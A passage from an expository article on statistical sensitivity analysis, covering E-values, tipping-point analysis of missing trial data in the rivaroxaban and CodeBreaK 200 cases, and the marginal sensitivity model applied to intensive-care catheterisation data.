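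Later papers also differ in how they interpret E-values. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a review of a class of diabetes drugs, reports E-values of 1.63 and 1.16 and warns against reading them "as evidence of causality". *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk*, a study of a blood test and preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, reports 1.73 and 1.46 and describes the association as "moderately robust". Its higher second value justifies some of the difference in tone. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver* is harder to defend, because it treats an E-value of 1.25, which a risk ratio of 1.04 is enough to reach, as the usual minimum for a "putatively causal relationship".

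An E-value is more useful when researchers suspect a particular confounder. *Causality or confounding?* describes a meta-analysis by Gaster and colleagues in which women who took antidepressants had 1.41 times the usual risk of miscarriage, which gives an E-value of 2.17. Pregnant women who take antidepressants are much more likely to drink heavily. Gaster and colleagues knew that the ratios linking alcohol to antidepressants and to miscarriage were both above 2.17, so they concluded that alcohol could explain the association.

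### Is it only the risk ratio again?

Critics point out that the E-value is a transformation of the risk ratio and adds no information about the study. VanderWeele and colleagues agree but reply that the scale affects what people notice. They argue that nobody would report the hundredth root of a risk ratio, which turns 4 into 1.014, even though it carries the same information.

The reply gives the hypothetical example of two studies that adjusted for the same confounders and both found a risk ratio of 1.18, one with an interval from 1.04 to 1.33 and the other from 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would treat the two as similar evidence. The E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and a hidden trait with ratios of 1.5 for both treatment and outcome is considerably rarer than one with ratios of 1.24. The reply is fair, because few people could calculate E-values in their heads. But E-values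 help only readers who have some idea of how strong the unmeasured confounders might be, and most of the papers in Blum's review showed no sign that their authors did.

### What the worst case assumes

*A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Sjölander, 2020) shows that the bound behind the E-value is not always sharp, contrary to what Ding and VanderWeele had stated. A bound is sharp if some possible confounder attains it. Suppose 90% of a population receives a treatment, and the outcome occurs in 99% of treated and 90% of untreated people, a risk ratio of 1.1. If s and t are both 10, the bounding factor allows a true ratio as low as 0.21. However, the observed data alone rule out any ratio below 0.9. Treating everyone would produce the outcome in at least 89% of the population, because that many people were treated and had it. Treating nobody would produce it in at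 most 99%, because 10% of the untreated, or 1% of the population, did not have it.

This criticism does not apply to the E-value, because the bound is always sharp at the point where it reaches 1. As the derivation above shows, if every treated person and a share 1/s of untreated people have the hidden trait, the observed risks follow exactly, and no risk has to exceed 100%. Sjölander concludes that the E-value is "never unnecessarily pessimistic". Sjölander (2024), in *Sharp bounds for causal effects based on Ding and VanderWeele's sensitivity parameters*, has since derived bounds that are sharp for all values of s and t, and they leave the E-value unchanged.

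A real confounder may bias a result much less than the worst possible one. MacLehose and colleagues, including Greenland and Poole, object that the method avoids assumptions about the confounder only by allowing for its least favourable distribution, which the formula does not show. In the infants' case, the worst-case trait is present in every formula-fed infant and in about one in seven breastfed infants. If only a fifth of the formula-fed infants and about 3% of the breastfed ones had it, the same two ratios of 7.26 would inflate the risk ratio by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.9, and the true ratio would still be about 2. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the E-value is extremely conservative for a rare confounder, and suggest avoiding it when the analyst knows that the confounder is rare.

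The difficulty is greater with many confounders, and critics have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Ioannidis and colleagues warned that dozens of weak hidden confounders might together exceed even a high E-value. Greenland warned that a low E-value can make a sound study look fragile, because recorded variables such as age and sex already account for much of the hidden confounding. MacLehose and colleagues went further, calling the calculation of E-values for wholly unsuspected confounders "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia".

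Sjölander and Greenland examined both worries with the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They tested whether patients who had used non-aspirin anti-inflammatory painkillers before diagnosis were more likely to develop depression, anxiety or stress disorders afterwards. They assumed that 14 recorded variables were the only confounders, so that adjusting for all of them gave the true risk ratio, 1.15. Then they left out some of the 14 and treated those as hidden.

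With all 14 variables hidden, the observed ratio was 1.24, an error of 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. The actual values of s and t were 9.93 and 261. An analyst who knew them would have divided 1.24 by a bounding factor of 9.6 and concluded that the true ratio might be as low as 0.13. Adjusting for the five most influential variables reduced the error to below 1%, but the lower bound was still only 0.70. The bound did not rise above 1 until the adjustment covered 11 of the 14 variables.

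The ratios are so large because s and t compare the most extreme combinations of all the hidden variables. For t, these are the riskiest and safest mixes of age, cancer type, marital status and so on. Very few patients have either mix, so those who do contribute little to the actual bias. The true s and t can therefore be far above a seemingly high E-value, which makes it poor reassurance, but the bias can still be small when they are. One data set is not enough to tell how often this happens, but the 14 variables are not obviously unusual.

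VanderWeele and colleagues reply that nobody needs to remove every trace of confounding. In an example they constructed, the hidden variable can take any whole-number value from zero upwards, so s is infinite and t is 55.6. Adjusting for the variable after grouping its values into five categories leaves an error of less than 1%, and for the grouped variable s is 2.17 and t is 1.55. An E-value of 3 would then be reassuring. Sjölander and Greenland accept the principle but doubt that researchers can guess plausible ratios for an imaginary grouping of variables they have never measured.

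They also disagree about what to do next. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that it may be time to look for better data if the hidden confounders could plausibly multiply the risk by five. In the Swedish example, following that advice would have meant abandoning an estimate that was wrong by 7%.

### Reporting rules and Cornfield's example

Blum and colleagues fear that a number so easy to calculate will replace thought about confounders. VanderWeele and Mathur responded to the review with guidelines recommending that authors report the E-value for the confidence limit as well as the estimate, and discuss which specific confounders might be missing. The guidelines also recommend comparing the E-value with known associations, either from earlier studies that recorded the missing variable or among the variables in the authors' own data. VanderWeele and Mathur consider the method most helpful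 when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when the study has adjusted for all the known confounders and only an unknown one remains. Sjölander and Greenland agree, but believe that few studies meet either condition.

The guidelines mainly mention associations with the outcome, but the Swedish data show why readers also need associations with the exposure. Age had the strongest link with psychiatric diagnoses, with a ratio of 2.9 between the youngest and oldest patients, but its link with painkiller use was only about 1.5. Musculoskeletal disease had the strongest link with painkiller use, at 2.4, and almost none with psychiatric diagnoses. Several recorded variables had one association above the E-value of 1.79, but none had both above it.

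VanderWeele also appealed to history in his 2022 defence of the E-value, *Are Greenland, Ioannidis and Poole opposed to the Cornfield conditions?* The comparison has some force, because Cornfield's inequality is the limiting case of the bounding factor when t is unlimited, and it too holds however common the hidden trait is. Anyone who rejects the E-value for ignoring prevalence should also object to the argument that helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer. But Cornfield and colleagues were explaining a ratio of 9. For a risk ratio of 1.25, typical of the papers in Blum's review, the inequality excludes only traits that are less than 1.25 times as common among treated people as among untreated people, which leaves a great many traits that it cannot exclude.

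### Benchmarks chosen in advance

Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues (2025) give a more recent view from a working group of the American Statistical Association in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation*. Several of them work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though the views are their own. The group recommends considering methods that need few assumptions and are understandable to clinicians, and it considers the E-value simple and interpretable. It also says deciding whether an E-value is large requires expert judgment, and it describes four ways to set a benchmark in the analysis plan before the analyst sees any outcomes.

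The example combines real control patients from a trial of a lung cancer vaccine with simulated treated patients, 1,500 in all. Treated patients were 1.68 times as likely to be alive after 60 months, with an interval from 1.55 to 1.82. The E-values are 2.75 for the estimate and 2.47 for the lower limit. Three of the benchmarks apply the E-value formula to the factor by which an adjustment changes the risk ratio. Most of the inputs are hypothetical.

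| Source of the benchmark | Input | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Published literature | No known risk factor more than doubles the chance of the outcome | 2.00 |
| An earlier, similar study | Adjustment changed the ratio by a factor of 1.25 | 1.81 |
| External data on a missing confounder | Adding the data changed the ratio by a factor of 1.17 | 1.62 |
| The study's own data | Adjustment changed the ratio from 1.87 to 1.68, a factor of 1.11 | 1.46 |

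Since 2.47 is above all four, Fang and colleagues would call the result robust by any of them. The literature benchmark does not quite support that conclusion, because it limits how strongly a hidden trait can affect survival but not how unevenly the trait can be distributed between treated and untreated patients. A trait that doubled the chance of survival and was 3.4 times as common among treated patients would have a bounding factor of 1.55, enough to bring the lower limit down to 1.

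The benchmark from the study's own data has a different weakness, because it depends on which variables the researchers recorded. Fang and colleagues describe the comparison of adjusted and unadjusted results as conservative, because the E-value concerns only the confounding that remains after adjustment. This is reasonable if the researchers recorded the most important confounders. If they recorded only irrelevant variables, adjustment would change nothing, the benchmark would be 1, and any result with an interval that excluded 1 would pass. The test can therefore be easier to pass when the researchers recorded less about their patients. A regulator who reviews the analysis plan can insist on a better benchmark before the results are known, but a reader of the published article has to accept the one it used.

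## Rivaroxaban before the US drug regulator: tipping-point analysis of missing data

Randomisation avoids hidden confounding, but patients can still leave a trial early, and those who leave may differ from those who stay in ways nobody records. The usual analysis assumes that the patients who left would have fared like similar patients who stayed. The trial's data cannot test this assumption, so statisticians use tipping-point analysis to calculate how much worse the missing patients would have to have done for the result to lose statistical significance. In 2012 the FDA had to decide whether the result of a trial of the heart drug rivaroxaban was reliable despite missing data.

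### The trial and the vote

Rivaroxaban, sold as Xarelto, prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, wanted to sell it for patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina). The FDA's Federal Register notice, *Cardiovascular and Renal Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2012), gives the proposed use as reducing "the risk of thrombotic cardiovascular events" in these patients.

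The evidence came from the ATLAS ACS 2-TIMI 51 trial, which randomly assigned 15,526 patients to a placebo or one of two doses of rivaroxaban. Healio's *FDA panel to reconsider Xarelto for treatment of ACS* (2014) reports a hazard ratio of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke with the two doses combined. A hazard is the rate of events among people who have not yet had one, so the drug appeared to lower that rate by 16%. Major bleeding unrelated to bypass surgery affected 1.3% of patients on the lower dose and 0.4% on placebo.

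In the rivaroxaban trial, 2,402 patients (15.5%) left early, 1,294 of them because they withdrew their consent. For more than 1,000 patients, the investigators did not know at the end whether the patient was alive. *Rivaroxaban's ACS Claim Faces Data Quality Hurdle*, in The Hospitalist, reports that two FDA reviewers disagreed about the data. Karen Hicks, the medical officer, recommended approval because the benefit had held up in numerous analyses. Thomas Marciniak, the medical team leader, objected that about 12% of patients had incomplete follow-up, while event rates in the rivaroxaban and placebo groups differed by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Marciniak was in the minority. CardioExchange (2012), a forum run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that the FDA's primary clinical and statistical reviews both supported approval.

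On 23 May 2012 the advisory committee voted 6 to 4 against approval, with one abstention. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects ACS Indication for Rivaroxaban*, several members who voted against were especially worried about the missing data because the result for the proposed dose was only marginally significant. The p-value was 0.039 among patients who took that dose alongside the standard pair of anti-clotting drugs. Some members also cited bleeding in the brain.

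The FDA followed its committee's non-binding advice, and Janssen's *FDA Issues Complete Response Letter for XARELTO (rivaroxaban)* (2012) announced the refusal on 21 June. In a briefing document that Healio quotes, FDA staff later gave two primary reasons for the refusal. The p-value was too weak to support approval, and incomplete follow-up was common enough that it "impugned the utility of the data".

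### Raising delta until the result tips

The analyst fills in the missing outcomes under the usual assumption, worsens the filled-in outcomes in the treatment group by an amount δ, and repeats the significance test, raising δ until the result is no longer significant.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes a version that works with odds. If r is the risk among patients who stayed and m the risk among those who left, then

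$$\log\frac{m}{1-m} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \delta.$$

At δ = 0 the two risks are equal. Adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^δ.

Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients on a drug and 2,000 on placebo, and 200 leave each group. Among those who stay, 8% of the drug group and 10.5% of the placebo group have a heart attack. If the missing patients had the same risks as the others in their group, the p-value is 0.010. The table shows how the result changes as the odds of a heart attack rise for the 200 missing patients in the drug group.

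| Odds multiplier for missing drug patients | Heart attacks among those 200 | Risk in the whole drug group | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8.00% | 0.010 |
| 1.35 | 21 | 8.25% | 0.021 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 8.35% | 0.029 |
| 1.8 | 27 | 8.55% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 30 | 8.68% | 0.068 |
| 3 | 41 | 9.27% | 0.23 |

The result tips at a multiplier of about 1.8 (δ = 0.59), which means 11 extra heart attacks among 200 people. In the row for 1.35, the missing drug patients have a 10.5% risk, the same as patients on placebo. The result would therefore hold even if everyone who left had lost all benefit from the drug, and it fails only if they did clearly worse than people who never took it.

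This calculation does not adjust the odds for the missing placebo patients. If the missing patients in both groups had 1.8 times the usual odds, the p-value would return to 0.010. If the missing placebo patients instead had half the usual odds, a multiplier of only 1.5 in the drug group would give a p-value of 0.085. The National Research Council therefore uses a separate δ for each group and repeats the test over a range of plausible pairs.

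Analysts usually draw each missing outcome at random, using the assumed risk, and repeat this to create many completed data sets. They test each one and pool the results, adding the variation between data sets to the ordinary sampling error so that simulated outcomes do not count as real observations.

Trials like ATLAS measure the time until an event, so a patient who leaves after six months still contributes six months of data. Here δ multiplies the hazard after the patient leaves:

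$$h'(t) = \delta\,\hat h(t), \qquad S'(t) = \hat S(t)^{\delta}, \qquad t > c,$$

where c is the time of leaving, ĥ is the hazard estimated from other patients, and S is the chance of remaining free of events from c until t. On this scale, δ = 1 means no violation. If a patient would otherwise have had a 90% chance of reaching the end of the trial without an event, δ = 2 lowers that chance to 0.9², or 81%.

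### Opposite readings of ATLAS

FDA reviewers ran tipping-point analyses of ATLAS and found that the benefit could lose its significance if leaving the trial was related to risk. The source is the programme of a meeting of industry and FDA statisticians, the American Statistical Association's *Strategies to Assess the Impact of Informative Missingness in Regulatory Submissions* (2026), which does not give the strength of relation required. The finding is hard to use without that figure, because a large enough δ would overturn the result of almost any trial with this much missing data. *The treatment of missing data in a large cardiovascular clinical outcomes study* (2016) also raised the assumed hazard after dropout in the rivaroxaban groups to find the point where significance was lost, but it concluded that the ATLAS findings were robust.

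Marciniak's figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias from missing data the results could tolerate. If the event rates differed by 1.25 percentage points and 12% of the patients on rivaroxaban had incomplete follow-up, each percentage point of extra risk among those patients removes 0.12 points from the difference. Johnson & Johnson's *Use of XARELTO in Acute Coronary Syndromes* gives a p-value of 0.008 for both doses combined. If the standard error stays the same, 2.7 points of extra risk would shrink the difference by about a quarter, and that result would lose significance. For the proposed dose, with its p-value of 0.039, the difference would only have to shrink by 5%, which takes half a point of extra risk. The FDA's two reasons for refusal were therefore closely connected, because a barely significant result can withstand very little bias from missing data.

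Sanjay Kaul, who had co-written an article on the trial's missing data, gave CardioExchange a specific reason to suspect such a bias. He said that patients who left because rivaroxaban made them bleed might also have been at higher risk of the clots that the trial was counting. If so, the usual analysis would understate the event rate in the rivaroxaban groups.

Some of these missing outcomes, unlike a hidden confounder, could still be recovered. After the refusal, Janssen searched for the 1,338 patients whose survival was unknown and traced 843, of whom 806 were alive and 37 had died. According to a statement quoted by CardioExchange, the deaths were evenly spread across the three treatment groups. This is evidence against a large δ for death, but it is little help with heart attacks and strokes, because a patient found alive may have had either. Committee members called the search "heroic"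 but thought it added little on the main outcome and slightly weakened the result for deaths from all causes, according to Citeline's *Recapturing Missing Vital Status Not Enough To Rescue Xarelto ACS Claim*.

### Three tipping points for one trial

The size of a tipping point also depends on how the analyst fills in the missing outcomes. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, compared three methods on two cancer trials, using data they reconstructed from published survival curves.

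The first trial, CodeBreaK 200, compared sotorasib with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy, in lung cancer. The hazard ratio for cancer growth or death was 0.66. Patients knew which drug they would get, and 13% of those assigned to docetaxel never took it, compared with 1.2% for sotorasib. The concern was that the docetaxel patients who left early would have done unusually well. The second trial, ExteNET, compared neratinib with placebo in early breast cancer and also found a hazard ratio of 0.66. More patients left the neratinib group early, so the concern was that those patients would have done badly.

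| Method for the early dropouts | Tipping point in CodeBreaK 200 | Tipping point in ExteNET |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply their hazard by δ | δ = 0.51 | δ = 2.12 |
| Give some of them an extreme outcome | 19% have no event before the data cut-off | 11% have an event on the day they leave |
| Draw their times from the best or worst observed | Best 45% of times | Worst 55% of times |

All the figures in a column describe the same conclusion from the same trial. In CodeBreaK 200, "19%" means four of about 21 patients, which makes the conclusion sound fragile, while a 49% cut in the hazard makes it sound more robust. Oodally and colleagues warn against comparing such percentages. Even δ depends on the model used to estimate the hazard. In their simulations, switching from a constant-hazard model to one in which the hazard can rise or fall moved the tipping point by up to 175% in added hazard.

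Oodally and colleagues therefore recommend translating each tipping point into a clinical scenario. For CodeBreaK 200, a δ of 0.51 means that the docetaxel patients who left had about half the hazard of those who stayed. Dividing 0.51 by 0.66 gives 0.77, so they would also have done better than patients on sotorasib. The researchers consider this unlikely because these patients had few other treatments available. But the survival curve moves little at the tipping point, and on that basis the researchers find the assumption not overly optimistic and suggest that the trial may lack robustness.

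Their translation for ExteNET appears to contain a mistake. They describe a δ of 2.12 as a hazard more than three times that of the placebo group, and call this highly improbable. But δ multiplies the hazard of the neratinib group, which is 0.66 times that of the placebo group. The resulting hazard is therefore 1.4 times that of the placebo group, which is much more plausible for patients who stopped the drug within weeks.

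The FDA and the sponsor had already disagreed about CodeBreaK 200 at an advisory committee meeting in October 2023. The FDA's analysis multiplied the hazard and reached its tipping point when the risk for patients who dropped out of the docetaxel group was reduced by 55%. The sponsor used a method without a hazard model to argue that its result was robust, and said the FDA's assumptions were too optimistic about the docetaxel group. The committee voted 10 to 2 against sotorasib, mainly because of the early dropouts, according to the American Statistical Association.

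### What the guideline leaves to the regulator

The international guideline on such analyses is the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which regulators and drug companies wrote together. It recommends planning a sensitivity analysis before the trial and handling missing data with "clinically plausible assumptions". It mentions tipping-point analysis as a way to measure "the extent of departures from assumptions that change the interpretation of the results". It does not set a δ that a trial must withstand or a scale for measuring it, and it leaves the company and the regulator to discuss which analysis to use.

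They have to settle, among other things, the starting risk to which the multiplier applies. In the example above, the tipping multiplier was 1.8 when the missing drug patients started with the risk of others on the drug. If they start with the placebo group's risk instead, the multiplier is only 1.33, although the result still tips at 27 heart attacks. The American Statistical Association notes that companies and the FDA often disagree about such choices. Regulators have asked for analyses that vary the assumptions in both treatment groups.

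The FDA is much better placed to make these judgments than someone reading a journal article. It employs physicians and statisticians, has access to the trial's data and can run its own analysis. It can also refuse approval, which gives the company a strong reason to look for missing patients. By contrast, the researchers whose studies Blum reviewed mostly judged their own E-values reassuring. Janssen had to show that the drug worked, so the FDA did not have to prove that the missing ATLAS patients had done badly.

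Hicks and Marciniak, though both experts, read the same files and reached opposite recommendations. The FDA had approved another heart drug, ticagrelor, in 2011, even though Marciniak had raised similar objections to its trial. TCTMD's *Rivaroxaban Offers Net Reduction in Fatal or Irreversible Events in ACS* reports that the European Medicines Agency approved rivaroxaban in 2013 for use after acute coronary syndrome. Regulators also weigh bleeding against benefit, so the disagreement may not have been about missing data alone.

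In the United States, the FDA refused approval a second time despite Janssen's tracing of patients. Janssen then filed a formal dispute, but the office that heard it considered a p-value of 0.024 too weak for approval based on a single trial. The company next proposed limiting treatment to 90 days. In January 2014 the committee voted 10 to 0 against, with one abstention (*FDA Panel Once Again Rejects ACS Indication for Rivaroxaban*, CardioExchange, 2014), and the FDA refused a third time in February.

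In its draft questions for the 2012 meeting, the FDA asked whether it should set standards for data quality in advance, as it does for statistical significance. Nine years later, E9(R1) asked companies to specify their sensitivity analyses in advance but still set no threshold for passing them.

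## Right heart catheterisation in intensive care: the marginal sensitivity model and how large is large

Doctors in intensive care sometimes thread a thin tube through a vein into the right side of a patient's heart to measure pressure and blood flow. In 1996 Connors and colleagues reported that patients who had this procedure, right heart catheterisation, were less likely to survive. Their data came from SUPPORT, an American study of 5,735 critically ill adults in five hospitals. *Confoundvis*, an R package for sensitivity analysis, uses the same data as its example. According to *confoundvis* (2026), 2,184 of the patients received a catheter within 24 hours, and 38.0% of them died within 30 days, compared with 30.6% of the others. (One public copy of the data has a column labelled as 30-day survival that really covers the whole follow-up, during which 64.9% died.)

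The harm remains after adjustment for the recorded traits, but doctors chose who got a catheter and may also have reacted to unrecorded signs of danger. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) calls hidden confounding a likely threat in these data, because experts recommend the catheter only when the best treatment is uncertain.

### The marginal sensitivity model

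The statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced the marginal sensitivity model in 2006 and applied it to these patients. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with recorded traits x receives the treatment, and e(x,u) the probability once we also know a hidden variable u. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le \Gamma.$$

Knowing the hidden variable changes a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ (many papers write Λ). At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. If 38% of patients with certain recorded traits receive a catheter, then at Γ = 1.2 the hidden variable can lower one patient's chance to 34% or raise another's to 42%.

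By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the middle equals

$$\frac{P(u \mid x, \text{treated})}{P(u \mid x, \text{untreated})},$$

which is how common the hidden trait is among treated patients relative to untreated patients with the same records. This is the ratio in Cornfield's inequality, now with a limit in both directions. The effect on the outcome is again unlimited, and u can even be the outcome itself. The ratio then compares how untreated patients would have fared under treatment with how treated patients did fare, so it is a density ratio. The model allows any conditional shift whose density ratios lie between 1/Γ and Γ, much as the hospital did for its sepsis classifier when it capped the density ratios at r.

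For the raw death rates, we can work out the tolerance by hand. At a given Γ, the patients without a catheter would have had a death rate of at least 38.0%/Γ with one, and the patients with a catheter would have had a rate of at most 30.6% × Γ without one. At Γ = 1.24 these limits are 30.6% and 38.0%. If the true rates were at these limits, each group would have died at the same rate either way, and the catheter would have no effect. The tolerance is therefore the risk ratio, 38.0/30.6. The E-value for the same ratio is higher, at 1.79, because it limits the hidden trait's effect on death as well as its link with treatment.

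### One patient against another, or against the average

Rosenbaum's Γ compares two patients with the same records, whereas the marginal Γ compares one patient with the whole group. Zhao and colleagues prove how the two are related. If M(Γ) is the set of hidden variables that the marginal model allows and R(Γ) the set that Rosenbaum's model allows, then

$$M(\sqrt{\Gamma}) \subseteq R(\Gamma) \subseteq M(\Gamma),$$

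where the second inclusion counts only hidden variables that are consistent with the observed data.

The first inclusion holds because two patients whose odds of treatment are each within a factor of √Γ of the group's odds are within a factor of Γ of each other. The second holds because the group's probability of treatment is an average of the individual probabilities, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. If no two patients' odds differ by more than a factor of Γ, no patient's odds can differ from the group's by more than that factor.

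Suppose half of a group has a one-in-three chance of treatment and the other half has a two-in-three chance, so the group's overall chance is one half. Each patient's odds differ from the group's by a factor of 2, but the odds of the two kinds of patient differ from each other by a factor of 4. If one kind were very rare, the group's odds would be almost the same as those of the common kind, and both models would give nearly the same number.

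So if the analysis is otherwise the same, a tolerance in Rosenbaum's model lies between the marginal tolerance and its square. Zhao and colleagues applied both models to survey data on 234 people who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish in a month and 873 who had eaten one or none. The fish eaters had more mercury in their blood. The difference was still significant at Γ = 2.72 under the marginal model and at 7.39, the square of 2.72, under Rosenbaum's. The two analyses also differ in other ways. For example, the matched analysis, which used Rosenbaum's model, assumes that fish has the same effect on everybody. Still, anyone who compared 2.72 with 7.39 without knowing which model each came from would greatly overestimate the difference in robustness.

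### Computing the bounds

Analyses under the marginal model usually start from inverse probability weighting. If a quarter of patients with certain traits receive a catheter, each of them counts as four patients in the average: once for themselves and three times for similar patients who did not get one. A hidden variable can change the 3 to anything between 3/Γ and 3Γ, so at Γ = 1.2 the patient's weight lies between 3.5 and 4.6. In general the weight is

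$$1 + z\,\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma} \le z \le \Gamma.$$

The analyst finds the lowest death rate that Γ allows under treatment by giving the treated patients who died their smallest possible weights and the treated survivors their largest. For an outcome with many values, such as mercury levels, Zhao and colleagues prove that the average is always most extreme when z is at one limit for everyone whose outcome is above some cut-off and at the other limit for everyone below it. A computer therefore only needs to try each possible cut-off.

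Tan's bounds ignored chance variation. Zhao and colleagues account for it with the percentile bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the data, with replacement, to form a new sample of the original size, then recompute the lower and upper bounds. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, they take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds as a 90% interval. In every resample the lower bound is no higher than the estimate that the true hidden variable would give, so the 5th percentile of the lower bounds is no higher than the 5th percentile of those estimates. The analyst therefore doesn't have to calculate a separate margin of error for every possible hidden variable, which would be infeasible.

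The method is unreliable when some patients had almost no chance of treatment, because the few of them who received it get very large weights. In simulations with 200 cases of this kind, intervals that should have failed 10% of the time failed up to 34% of the time.

### Why a loose bound understates the tolerance

Dorn and Guo (2021) show in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that these bounds are almost always wider than necessary. Suppose doctors treat half of the younger patients and half of the older ones. At Γ = 2, the search over weights includes a scenario in which they treat a third of the younger patients and two thirds of the older ones. Every patient's odds of treatment stay within the permitted factor of 2, but we know from the records that doctors treated half of each group, so the scenario is false.

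A real hidden variable has to reproduce the recorded treatment rate for every kind of patient, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. Tan noticed these constraints but thought imposing them all was intractable. Dorn and Guo prove that a single constraint, based on one quantile of the outcome for each kind of patient, has the same effect as all of them and gives sharp bounds.

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, later found a simpler way to write the sharp bounds. Let μ(x) be the average outcome among treated patients with traits x, and T(x) the average among the share 1/(1+Γ) of them with the highest outcomes. The highest average that untreated patients with those traits could have had under treatment is

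$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mu(x) + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)T(x).$$

At Γ = 2 this gives equal weight to the overall average and the average of the top third. As Γ grows, the top group shrinks and its average gets more weight.

Sharp bounds improve more on the older bounds when the recorded traits predict the outcome well. In an artificial example by Dorn and Guo, the sharp range for the average outcome at Γ = 2 is −0.27 to 0.27, however much the outcome varies with the recorded trait. The older range widens as that variation grows. If the recorded trait accounts for nine times as much of the variance as chance does, the older range is at least 3.2 times as wide as the sharp one.

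A range that is too wide reaches zero at too small a Γ, so the reported tolerance is lower than the data justify. Dorn and Guo warn that, unless the bounds are sharp, a reader cannot call a finding fragile just because zero lies within them at a small Γ. Sharp bounds require an estimate of the quantile. In large samples, if the analyst has estimated the treatment probabilities correctly, a poor quantile estimate can only widen the range and so lower the tolerance.

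An instrument, something that influences who gets treated but affects the outcome only through the treatment, can narrow the range further. In *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) use the lottery from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which gave some people the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Combining the lottery with a limit on hidden confounding allows stronger conclusions about how Medicaid affects emergency department visits.

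### Limiting the average violation

In the marginal sensitivity model, Γ limits how much a hidden trait can change any patient's odds of treatment, so a few unusual patients can determine its value. Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment, and 1% have a hidden trait that multiplies their odds of treatment by 10. Then Γ must be at least 10, and the worst case at Γ = 10 allows everyone's odds to change by that factor. But only 1.8% of treated and 0.2% of untreated patients have the trait, so it cannot shift the difference between the two groups' death rates by more than 1.6 percentage points.

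Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, propose limiting the average violation instead. They apply a convex function f to the odds ratio, average the result over the hidden variable, and require this average to be at most ρ for every combination of recorded traits. The average is zero when there is no hidden confounding. With f(t) = t log t, the model limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of the outcomes that untreated patients would have had under treatment and those of treated patients with the same traits.

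On this scale, the rare trait scores about 0.03. If half of the patients instead had their odds multiplied by 10 and the other half divided by 10, the divergence would be 1.9, although Γ would still be 10. Jin, Ren and Zhou also describe a hidden variable that follows a bell curve and changes the logarithm of the odds in proportion to its value. Extreme values change the odds by more than any fixed factor, so no finite Γ describes this variable, but its average divergence is finite. However, the reader now has to decide whether an average divergence of, say, 0.1 is plausible, which is harder to picture than a change in one patient's odds.

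### The catheter's tolerance

*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the sharp bounds to the time until an event and reanalyses the catheter data with 47 recorded variables. If there is no hidden confounding, the catheter shortens survival by about a day over the first 30 days. For the catheter's effect on the chance of surviving 30 days, the older bounds reach zero at Γ = 1.15 and the sharp bounds at about 1.2. These values do not account for chance variation. Baitairian and colleagues note that Dorn and colleagues had also found a sharp tolerance close to 1.2, with 30-day survival as a yes-or-no outcome.

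Other methods, which use different scales, also suggest that the result is fragile. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, reanalysed the data using improved estimates and concluded that the harmful effect could barely hold at 1.2. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation* (2021), adding one hypothetical confounder made the interval include zero, although only 4% of the predicted effects changed sign.

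Bonvini and Kennedy (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding*, instead asked what proportion of patients hidden confounding would have to affect for the bounds to include zero. They found a threshold of 4.89%, with a 95% interval from 1.50% to 8.28%, assuming the confounding is as severe as possible for those patients. At half that severity, the threshold rises to 11%. They also mention that earlier sensitivity analyses of the same study had suggested its conclusion was robust.

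### Benchmarks from the recorded variables

Baitairian and colleagues used benchmarking to judge whether 1.2 is small. They left out each recorded variable in turn, re-estimated every patient's odds of receiving a catheter, and noted the largest factor by which any patient's odds changed. Some variables have several categories, so the 47 variables gave 55 benchmarks.

| Variable left out | Largest change in any patient's odds |
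|---|---|
| Weakened immune system | 1.07 |
| Sex | 1.08 |
| Age | 1.19 |
| Education | 1.50 |
| *Median of all 55* | *1.63* |
| Do-not-resuscitate order | 1.99 |
| Average blood pressure | 4.86 |
| Albumin in the blood | 19.5 |
| Blood oxygen relative to oxygen supplied | 35.6 |

Of the 55 benchmarks, 46 are above 1.2. Baitairian and colleagues conclude that the finding is not robust, because "small" confounders could explain it away.

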